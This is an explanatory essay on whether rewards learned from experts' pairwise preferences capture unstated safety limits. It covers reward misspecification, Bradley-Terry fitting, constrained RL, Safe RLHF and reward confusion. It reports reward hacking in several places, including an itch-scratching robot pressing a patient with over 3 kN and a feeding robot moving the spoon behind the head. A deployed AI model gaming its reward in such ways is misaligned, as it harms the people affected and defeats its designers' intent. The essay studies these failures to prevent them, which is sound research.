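# Can a Reward Learned from Experts' Preferences Capture the Limits a Hand-Written Reward Omits?

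## What is a hand-written reward, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, and the total reward over a trajectory is the return. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the return. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment determines which states and actions exist and what follows from them, but a person has to design the reward.

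A hand-written reward is a scoring rule that a person writes explicitly, usually as a few lines of code. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the rule for a standard simulated walking robot rewards survival and forward movement and penalizes effort. Many hand-written rewards are similar weighted sums of a few measured quantities. A learned reward is instead a scoring function fitted to people's judgments about which of two items is better. Learned rewards are appealing because experts often know more than they write down. If that knowledge shapes their judgments, the reward might reflect conditions that nobody spelled out.

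### A pump with a pressure limit

Suppose some engineers want an agent to control a pump. They write a reward equal to the pump's output. They all know that pressure above 10 is dangerous, but the reward does not mention pressure. The agent can produce three runs:

| Run | Output | Pressure | Rank by the hand-written reward | Rank by the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
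| C | 14 | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Output is the main goal of the task. The pressure ceiling is a limit, meaning a condition under which the main goal should be given up, capped or not pursued. Doctors know limits too, such as which group of patients must not be given a generally useful drug. An agent that learns run C has made no mistake according to the reward it received.

The engineers could also have included pressure but given it too little weight. Suppose they wrote "output minus the excess over 10". Run C would score 14 − 2 = 12 and still come first. Subtracting four points per unit of excess instead of one would lower C's score to 6, and B would win. A better weight fixes this mistake, but if the reward omits pressure entirely, somebody has to notice that it is missing, because no choice of weights on output alone will account for it.

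Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, build this division into a procedure for non-experts. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each matters, then picks measurable quantities to stand for them, and only then fits the weights to someone's preferences. Earlier, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted reward errors into three types. Misweighting uses the right quantities in the wrong proportions. An ontological error uses different quantities to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A scope error measures over too narrow an area, for instance by monitoring traffic only on highways, which pushes congestion into local streets. Omission is not a separate type in this classification, which treats a simulated pandemic policy that ignores political cost as an ontological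 error.

Leaving a quantity out of a reward gives it no value. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists missing attributes as a separate flaw for this reason, since a reward does not change with outcomes it does not measure. Its example is a driving reward that counts progress and ignores the passenger, which may well produce a car that lurches. In the pump, extra output brings extra pressure, so an agent that pushes output up also pushes pressure up rather than letting it drift. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats the general case, in which a person cares about a number of attributes and the reward covers only some of them. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

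### How often skilled people get it wrong

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on reward writing. It gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Participants set the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

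Giving 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been a correct reward. Yet 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under it did worse than it should for at least some placements of food and water. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) had rated how good each situation was on its own, and few considered how the rewards add up over a run.

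Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 people (68%) overfitted their rewards to their algorithm or settings. They counted a reward as overfitted if another reward that the same person had tried did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. The 22 exclude people who tried only one reward or whose final reward was invalid even in the easy layouts.

This is strong evidence that trained people misjudge weights, but not really evidence that they omit things, because the experimenters had supplied every relevant feature in advance. The same is true of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), in which eleven practitioners tuned a given set of eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, guided by a domain expert's choices between pairs of landings. One group had only those choices, and agents trained on its rewards landed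 on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other group also saw a running score of how well their reward's ordering agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups had only five and six people, so the exact percentages mean little. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had reported a similar gain with 11 users in the food-and-water grid, where the agreement score raised the rate at which they picked a working reward by 41%. In both studies, checking rewards against someone's preferences caught errors that the designers had missed by inspection.

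Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) provide some evidence on the other side in *Goals vs. Rewards*. They expected people without AI expertise to find it easier to specify simple tasks by stating goals than by writing rewards, but found them about as good at both. This is little evidence that people include the necessary limits in their rewards, because they can forget limits just as easily when stating goals.

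Published rewards for self-driving cars give better evidence of omission. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms of such rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They cite nine papers whose rewards leave out comfort. The rewards they examined consistently omit fuel and other costs, and none adapts to the driving context, such as weather or the type of road. The limits that are included tend to be soft. No paper strictly enforces the speed limit, and those that address speeding penalize it more the further the car exceeds the limit.

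The earlier review by Knox and colleagues covered 19 papers and examined more closely what the rewards imply. They compared a drive in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could work out both totals for nine rewards, and seven of those gave the drive that crashed the higher total. They then calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to average for each reward to score driving above staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score higher for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.) All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent's behaviour looked satisfactory.

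The crash result is mostly a weighting problem, since driving rewards commonly penalize collisions, but too lightly relative to progress. Comfort and cost, by contrast, are left out. It is hard to say how much of this is due to ignorance, because these rewards come from research papers, not cars on sale, and a researcher testing a lane-change algorithm may drop comfort knowingly. The reviews do show that researchers write, publish and reuse rewards with obvious gaps, though they surely know that passengers care about comfort.

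Having a language model write the reward has not closed the gap. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had a model write rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway driving. Rewards written from an extremely detailed description of the wanted reward were often no better aligned than those written without one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent on it, looks at the results and revises. One agent produced this way, for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. No carer would need to be told not to do this. According to the paper, task descriptions usually state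 what to achieve but leave out much of how to do it, and many limits concern how a task is done.

### Learning a reward from pairs

If people leave limits out when they write, perhaps they will put them in when they choose. The method has four steps.

1. Show an expert two items, such as two runs of the pump.
2. Record which one the expert judges better. This record is a preference label.
3. Fit a scoring function so that preferred items tend to score higher than rejected ones.
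4. Train the agent with that function as its reward.

The third step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(i)$ for the score of item $i$. The model says that the chance of a person preferring $i$ to $j$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(i) - r(j))}}$$

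Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches one as the gap widens. When the items are trajectories, $r$ is the sum of the rewards at each step. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' points to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting then means choosing the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice a computer minimises the loss

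$$L = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log P(w \succ l)$$

where each pair consists of a preferred item $w$ and a rejected item $l$. Try it on the pump. An engineer prefers B to C. If the score is simply output, the gap is 10 − 14 = −4, the model gives the engineer's actual choice a chance of 1.8%, and that one label adds about 4.0 to the loss. A function that scores B at 2 and C at −1 gives the choice a chance of 95% and adds only 0.05. The fitting procedure therefore moves away from "output is all that matters", and it does so although nobody has mentioned pressure. That, in miniature, is the case for learned rewards.

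Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the method could work with modern neural networks. Earlier systems that learned from comparisons had mostly handled small problems or relied on hand-coded features. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell. As the agent trained on the current score, its new behaviour supplied new clips, and the labels on those clips updated the score. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time.

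With 700 human labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks whose true reward they never saw. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip, but a backflip is a main goal that any viewer can recognise. Most of the labellers on the robot tasks were contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the job, so the experiments hardly tested whether the learned reward captures an expert's unstated limits.

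The recipe has since become the standard way to train language models on human judgments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley-Terry version as canonical, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still starts from it, with two answers to the same prompt in place of two clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry assumption for simulated human labels but note that it can be limiting, and they switch to a version without the built-in noise when a language model supplies the labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead keeps the hand-written reward and uses preferences only to correct it.

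### Four places where a limit can be lost

An engineer may know that pressure above 10 is dangerous, but that limit can be lost at four points before it results in an agent that keeps the pressure below 10.

1. The expert does not apply it when choosing. An engineer comparing two output charts at speed may pick run C and think of the pressure afterwards. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds over an average pair, which is enough to recognise a stumble and perhaps not enough to recall a safety rule.

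2. The pairs do not show it. If the engineers only ever compare A with B, they will choose B, and a score equal to output explains that choice perfectly well. A limit can also be invisible in every pair. The standard versions of the robot tasks charge the agent for large torques, the turning forces at its joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that charge from the tasks, because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Here the written reward contained something that the comparisons could not have taught.

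3. The score cannot hold it. Suppose the scoring function receives output and nothing else. To fit the engineers' labels it could learn that 10 is the ideal output and 14 is too much. This reproduces their ranking of all three runs, and it is wrong on any day when the pump can deliver 14 at a pressure of 8.

4. Training exploits the score where it is wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference, and notes that such a score can track real quality early in training and break down once the agent reaches unfamiliar territory. Christiano and colleagues met this in the video game Pong when they collected all their labels at the start and none later. The learned score had captured only part of the aim, and some agents learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to win one, in rallies that repeated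 the same sequence over and over.

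## Can a score learned from comparisons represent a limit?

Suppose the scoring function receives pressure as well as output, and subtracts a penalty of 20 whenever pressure passes the pump's ceiling of 10. Run C then scores 14 − 20 = −6, far below run B's 10. But this penalty deters a breach only if the breach gains less than 20 units of output. A breach that gains 15 lowers the score by 5, while one that gains 25 raises it by 5, and training on this score will teach the agent to breach in that case. The engineers had in mind a constraint, which is a bound that must hold whatever the gain from breaking it.

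### When a penalty is enough

A large enough penalty can sometimes have the same effect as a constraint. If no breach can gain more than 25, a penalty of 30 deters all of them. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a general version for deterministic systems with bounded rewards, in which certain states count as failures. Some finite penalty is enough as long as failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable. Above that size, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever it still can and does the task as well as any safe controller could.

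The penalty required depends on how much the agent can gain from a breach and how long failure takes to arrive. Delay matters because reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure 10 steps after the point of no return counts for about 35% of its penalty, so the penalty must be almost three times as large as for an immediate failure. At 50 steps it must be 194 times as large. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a similar comparison to set a penalty large enough that the worst safe future, in which the agent collects the minimum reward forever, is still better than any action that leads to an unsafe state.

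Both calculations depend on facts about one environment. If the engineers fit a stronger motor, or one whose damage takes longer to show, the old penalty may be too small. They could choose an enormous penalty to be safe, which in theory does no harm, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice it can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

The usual way to write a constraint down is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward $r$ and a discount factor. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ and a threshold $d$, and asks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

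$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

For the pump, the cost could be 1 for every step with pressure above 10 and 0 otherwise. Setting $d = 0$ then forbids all breaches, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. A larger $d$ allows some breaches.

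Penalties suit the first case much better than the second. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action and a profitable one that leads to failure, and the threshold allows it to take the profitable action 10% of the time. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions are worth the same, so every mixture of them is optimal, including constant failure. The best policy within the threshold takes the profitable action 10% of the time, but no penalty makes that policy the only optimal one.

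### What a sum of rewards cannot express

This difficulty is one case of a more general problem with Markov rewards, which most reinforcement learning uses. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and sometimes the next state). Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that one such reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule with several objectives only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighting of those objectives. The rule "maximise one quantity, provided another reaches a threshold" is not a fixed weighting, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

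The pump shows why. Say the engineers tolerate one breach per run on average, and compare three policies:

| Policy | Average output | Average breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 12 | 1 |
| Reckless | 30 | 2 |

They would rank moderate first, cautious second and reckless last. No single penalty per breach can produce this ranking, because it would have to be less than 2 for moderate to beat cautious and more than 10 for cautious to beat reckless.

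An important objection to this result, which Skalse and Abate note, is that a Markov reward can pick out any deterministic policy that does not change over time, if only the single best policy matters. They use the stricter test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed ones correctly. That test seems right for limits, because an agent that falls short of the optimum should lose output rather than exceed the pressure limit. Still, the theorem rules out an exact match and does not measure the harm from an approximate one, which Skalse and Abate leave as an open question.

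Some limits concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is an instruction to always remain able to return to the starting point. For any one environment, someone could write an ordinary reward with the same effect by working out every state from which the agent can return. But no single reward has this effect in all environments, so those states have to be worked out again whenever the environment changes.

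Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, find similar gaps for other kinds of task. One example is an agent on a grid that may go in any direction but must then always keep to it. If the state records only position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the rest. The same problem arises with a medical rule that allows either of two drugs but forbids switching a patient between them. Adding the earlier choice to the state fixes this, but the state can become very large when a limit depends on a long history. Abel and colleagues also drew random tasks in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no matching reward. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in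 all of them.

A learned reward of the usual kind has the same gaps, because it is also a sum over steps. A score for a whole run or a whole written answer avoids some of them, since it can rank any finite list of items in any order. It still cannot express a limit on an average, for the same reason that a penalty per breach cannot.

### What comparisons leave open

Even when a suitable score exists, comparisons may not identify it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no choice probability. Scores of 8, 10 and −6 for runs A, B and C fit the engineers' labels exactly as well as 108, 110 and 94. This shift does not affect an agent that only maximises the score of whole runs, but a constraint needs a score at which runs become unsafe, and the comparisons do not determine that score. An expert prefers the less dangerous of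 two dangerous runs and may prefer whichever of two safe runs has more margin, so the labels do not show whether the runs were dangerous or safe.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even infinitely many labels leave the constant undetermined if the expert compares only complete runs from the start. The constant becomes determined if the expert can also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, because the empty fragment has a total reward of zero.

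Comparisons are also poor at showing how bad a breach is. Suppose the true scores really are 8, 10 and −6. Then B beats A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(10-8)}} \approx 0.88$$

and it beats C almost surely: the model expects an engineer to choose C about once in nine million comparisons. Now make the penalty ten times as large, 200 instead of 20, so that C scores −186. The engineer's labels would barely change, because almost every one already favoured B. Ten thousand labels could not separate the two penalties.

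An agent that faces uncertainty needs to know which score for run C is right. For example, a valve setting might give a safe output of 12 in 95% of runs and repeat run C in the other 5%. If C scores −6, the setting averages 11.1 and beats the certain 10 from run B, but if C scores −186, the average falls to 2.1 and the agent should choose B.

In principle, how often people choose the worse of two items shows the size of the gap between them. Skalse and colleagues point out that a perfectly consistent expert therefore reveals less than an erratic one, since consistent choices give only the order. They add that inferring the size from mistakes depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Real mistakes may have little to do with the gap. For example, Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random, which implies that people choose the worse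 item at least 5% of the time, however bad it is. And an expert who treats the pressure ceiling as a true constraint never prefers an option that breaches it, whatever the gain. Any sufficiently large penalty explains such choices, so the size of the fitted penalty may reflect little more than when the fitting stopped.

Even infinitely many comparisons don't restrict the reward for transitions that are impossible in the environment where people made the comparisons. This matters when an agent moves to a new environment where those transitions can happen. If the old pump could never jump from a pressure of 5 to 15 in one step and the new one can, the comparisons don't restrict the score for that jump.

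### Asking separately whether an item is safe

A fairly simple way to get the missing zero is to ask annotators for it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 written categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, a model asked how to become a serial killer might give one detailed reply and one refusal. The detailed reply would rank higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness, but a single overall label could record only one of these judgments.

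From the helpfulness rankings, Dai and colleagues fitted a reward $R$. From the harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe marks, they fitted a cost $C$, which is higher for more harmful answers. The marks enter through a neat device. Imagine an answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of zero. Marking an answer $y$ as unsafe then amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance of that as

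$$P(y \text{ is unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C(y)}}$$

The model predicts that annotators will mark an answer with cost 2 unsafe 88% of the time. Adding 100 to every cost would now make it predict that they mark every answer unsafe, so each safe mark would worsen its fit to the data.

Training then maximises $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is within the limit, so nobody has to guess the size of the penalty in advance. But $\lambda$ adjusts only during training, so a model that is later given different prompts keeps the balance between reward and cost that it reached in training.

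After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The whole drop can't be attributed to the separate labels, because the starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and readily produced harmful answers, and the researchers added new adversarial prompts in the second and third rounds. Two comparisons test the separate labels more directly. In the first, annotators gave one overall preference instead. They agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, against 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, and training on the overall preference improved harmlessness much less. That test changed both the labels and the training method, so it does not separate their effects. The second comparison kept both scores but fixed the weight on cost, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one aim to the other, and even the moderate ones did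 worse than the adjustable multiplier.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier data set of the same kind, reports that its helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safety mark. This is expected, because its annotators ranked helpfulness separately from safety, but it means that a score can fit one kind of judgment well and contain almost no information about a limit.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they found this hard to guarantee and used a weaker limit on the average cost instead. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* that later work commonly makes the same compromise, because neural networks are hard to train when every possible output must meet the bound. The average can meet this limit even when some answers have a cost above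 zero, since costs can be negative. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1 and the constraint holds. Yet the tenth answer is unsafe by the definition in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which requires each answer's cost to be at most zero. Dai and colleagues can make the limit stricter by adding a constant to the average, but low-cost answers can still offset a high-cost one.

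*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also objects that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. Several later methods try to improve on Safe RLHF. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

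### Why a known threshold may still not hold

Setting the zero point of a learned cost does not determine how large the cost of a breach is, and the average cost depends on that size. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, show that this can make a learned constraint fail in practice. In their setting, the reward is known but the safety cost and its threshold are not. As in Safe RLHF, the data consist of comparisons between runs and a safe or unsafe label for each run. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary threshold trajectory whose true cost is $d$ and whose learned cost is zero.

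They argue that true safety costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs are far worse than the rest because one accident leads to others, and that Bradley-Terry fits tend to produce a more symmetric spread. A robot that has hit one obstacle, for example, is more likely to hit the next. Suppose the limit on average cost is 20, and nine of ten runs have a true cost of 10 while the tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, so the policy breaks the limit. A learned cost of −1 for each of the nine and 2 for the tenth ranks the runs correctly and gives only the unsafe run a positive cost. But the average learned cost is −0.7, so the policy counts as safe in training.

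To fix this, Li and colleagues add a dead zone, a margin $\delta$ that applies only to unsafe runs. The standard loss pushes an unsafe run's learned cost $\hat C$ above zero. The new loss replaces $\hat C$ with $\hat C - \delta$ when computing the probability that the run is unsafe, which pushes the cost above $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the computed probability for an unsafe run with a cost of 0.5 falls from 62% to 38%, so training raises its cost further. They prove that, from the same starting point and with the same step size, the new loss gives every unsafe run a higher cost than the standard loss does.

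They tested the method on simulated robots, with a standard Bradley-Terry version adapted from Safe RLHF for comparison. Another agent trained on the true costs, to show what was achievable. In the three navigation tasks, the robot has to reach a target, push an object or press a button without hitting anything. Each cell gives the true cost and then the return, averaged over five training runs:

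| Task (limit) | True costs known | Standard model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.70 / 23.50 | 26.97 / 24.26 | 18.50 / 23.41 |
| Push (35) | 36.17 / 4.77 | 41.85 / 4.09 | 34.86 / 3.20 |
| Button (40) | 38.25 / 8.96 | 50.78 / 9.01 | 37.51 / 8.73 |

The standard model exceeded all three limits, although its learned cost had settled close to zero. The new model stayed within all three on average, with little loss of return on Goal and Button but a loss of about a fifth on Push. The gap was smaller in three walking and running tasks with a limit of 5, where the standard model reached 5.58, 4.91 and 5.89. In two driving tasks, the standard model again exceeded the limit and the new model did not.

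These problems were barely visible in how accurately the models predicted an expert's judgments. The standard model scored 85% on Goal and 82% on Button, against 87% and 80% for the new one. Accuracy alone would have given no good reason to avoid the standard model, which overshot Button's limit by a quarter.

The dead zone explains only part of the improvement. The full method also rewards variation in the learned costs, which mainly raised the return, and collects fresh labels while the agent trains. Without the fresh labels, the true cost on Goal was 22.70, still over the limit. The labels also do not determine how heavy the tail should be. A margin of 0.1 was too small and 2 made the agent overcautious, while 1 came closest to the true distribution of costs. An expert usually cannot supply that distribution, though a simulator can. During training, the method adjusts the margin until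 the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. In the ten-run example, both shares are already one in ten, so the adjustment would not correct the error.

The experts in the robot and driving tests were also simulated, by a program that knew the true costs and thresholds and answered up to 20,000 queries per task. Li and colleagues state that their framework assumes feedback free of noise and inconsistency. They also ran a preliminary test on a small language model, using the human labels from Safe RLHF, and another model judged the results. The new method's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the method can recover a numerical limit from fallible experts.

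Both remedies also achieve only part of what was originally hoped for from learned rewards. The expert no longer has to say where the limit lies, but somebody still has to know that there is one and ask about it, because an engineer who answers only "which run is better?" doesn't provide the label that fixes the score's zero.

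## What must the compared examples show for a limit to be learned?

Even if engineers judge every pair correctly, their labels provide information only about the runs in those pairs. Suppose every compared run stays below a pressure of 10. No run then incurs the penalty for passing 10, so a penalty of 0 fits the labels as well as a penalty of 1,000. Coverage, the extent to which the compared items include the situations in which a limit matters, is zero in this example.

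In real records, breaches are more likely to be rare than absent. Say that 1% of runs breach the limit and the engineers compare runs drawn at random. The chance that a pair contains exactly one breach is

$$2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0198$$

or 1.98%, so 1,000 labels include about 20 that bear on the limit. Not all 20 help, because a breaching run that also has the lower output would lose even if output were all that mattered. If labellers answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about one of the 20 will also be wrong. The engineers would do much better to pair each breaching run with a safe one, which gives 20 relevant labels from 20 comparisons.

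### What the fit recovers when its assumptions fail

Real choices may not match any score. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, and no three numbers can reproduce that. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a Bradley-Terry fit finds in such cases. Let $\omega_{ij}$ be the true chance that people choose item $i$ over item $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the share of comparisons that involve this pair. They prove that the average loss per label is

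$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\, D\big(\omega_{ij},\, P(i \succ j)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the true chance equals the model's chance and grows as they move apart. The fit therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry score on the pairs that people actually compared. If no score fits everything, common pairs count for more than rare ones, and pairs that nobody compared count for nothing.

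More labels do not fix this kind of mismatch. In one simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preferences so that no score could reproduce them, then raised the number of labels from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted chances fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 for preferences that a score could reproduce. The researchers also warn that the model may fit badly when someone makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. This is a problem for learning limits, because an obvious way to show a limit is to edit an item so that it respects one more limit than before.

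In their analysis, two things make a score easier to learn from a finite number of labels. One is a large margin, which is a wide gap between the scores of the two items in a pair. The other is high connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs distinguish candidate scores, relative to how much those scores differ on the items that will matter later. If two pump scores differ only in their penalty for breaching the limit, and later runs breach it but no compared run does, connectivity is zero and there is no longer a guarantee on the error.

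The same calculation works for rare breaches. Suppose 1% of compared runs breach the limit, but half of later runs do because an agent has learned to push output up. If the two scores' penalties for a breach differ by $p$, the squared difference between the scores' gaps averages $0.0198p^2$ over the compared pairs, and the difference between the scores has a variance of $0.25p^2$ over later runs. The ratio of the first figure to the second is about 0.08, but it would be 2 if half of the compared runs had breached the limit. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so this drop makes the bound about 25 times as large.

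Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested all of them on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
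| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The models trained on the first two sets, which emphasise safety, did worst on general instructions despite good margins. Transfer in the other direction, from general comparisons to safety, matters more for limits, but this experiment did not test it. There is no obvious reason to expect it to be easier.

### Confounding and missing inputs

Even when the comparisons include breaches, the learned score can penalise the wrong thing. Suppose the pump vibrates visibly in every run above 10 and in no other run. A penalty of 20 on high pressure, a penalty of 20 on vibration and a penalty of 10 on each all fit the labels equally well. If the engineers then mount the pump on rubber to stop the vibration, the penalty for a breach is 20, 0 or 10, depending on which score the fit found. An agent might also find a way to exceed the limit without shaking the pump,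 since a score that penalises only vibration rewards this. To distinguish between these scores, the engineers need a pair in which high pressure and vibration don't occur together, such as a breach without vibration compared with a safe run.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated robot tasks. They generated labels from a known true reward, fitted a score to 52,326 pairs in each task, and gave it every input it needed. Then they trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one:

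| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the worse agent higher, so the failure came from the reward, not the training.

In the feeding task, nearly all the compared runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front of the face, so the learned score rewarded a lower signed distance (the spoon's position minus the mouth's) instead of a lower absolute distance. The two are equal until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed distance keeps falling beyond it, so the robot scored even better by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The score's inputs included the robot's joint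 angles and speeds, which were not directly relevant to the goal. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed all such inputs, and the more they left in, the worse it got.

Removing inputs is dangerous, though, if the limit depends on one of them. A score that does not receive pressure can learn a pressure limit only through inputs that correlate with pressure. Suppose the score receives the motor's temperature, and the motor runs hot in 90% of breaches and 5% of safe runs. Among 1,000 runs with 10 breaches, about 59 are hot and only 9 of those are breaches. The engineers have no objection to the other 50, so the fitted score will penalize heat only slightly, and the one cool breach will receive no penalty. A pressure sensor might fix this, but more labels of the same kind will not. Tien and colleagues found that reward confusion can get worse when relevant inputs are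 hidden from the score or when the labels are noisy.

### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

The standard method assumes that people compare clips by the sum of the rewards within each, known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, which they call regret. The difference matters for limits because a clip can end just before a breach. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because only the second has lost any points so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

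Write $V^*(s)$ for the best expected total reward from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best expected total after first taking action $a$ there. The regret of a clip is

$$\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

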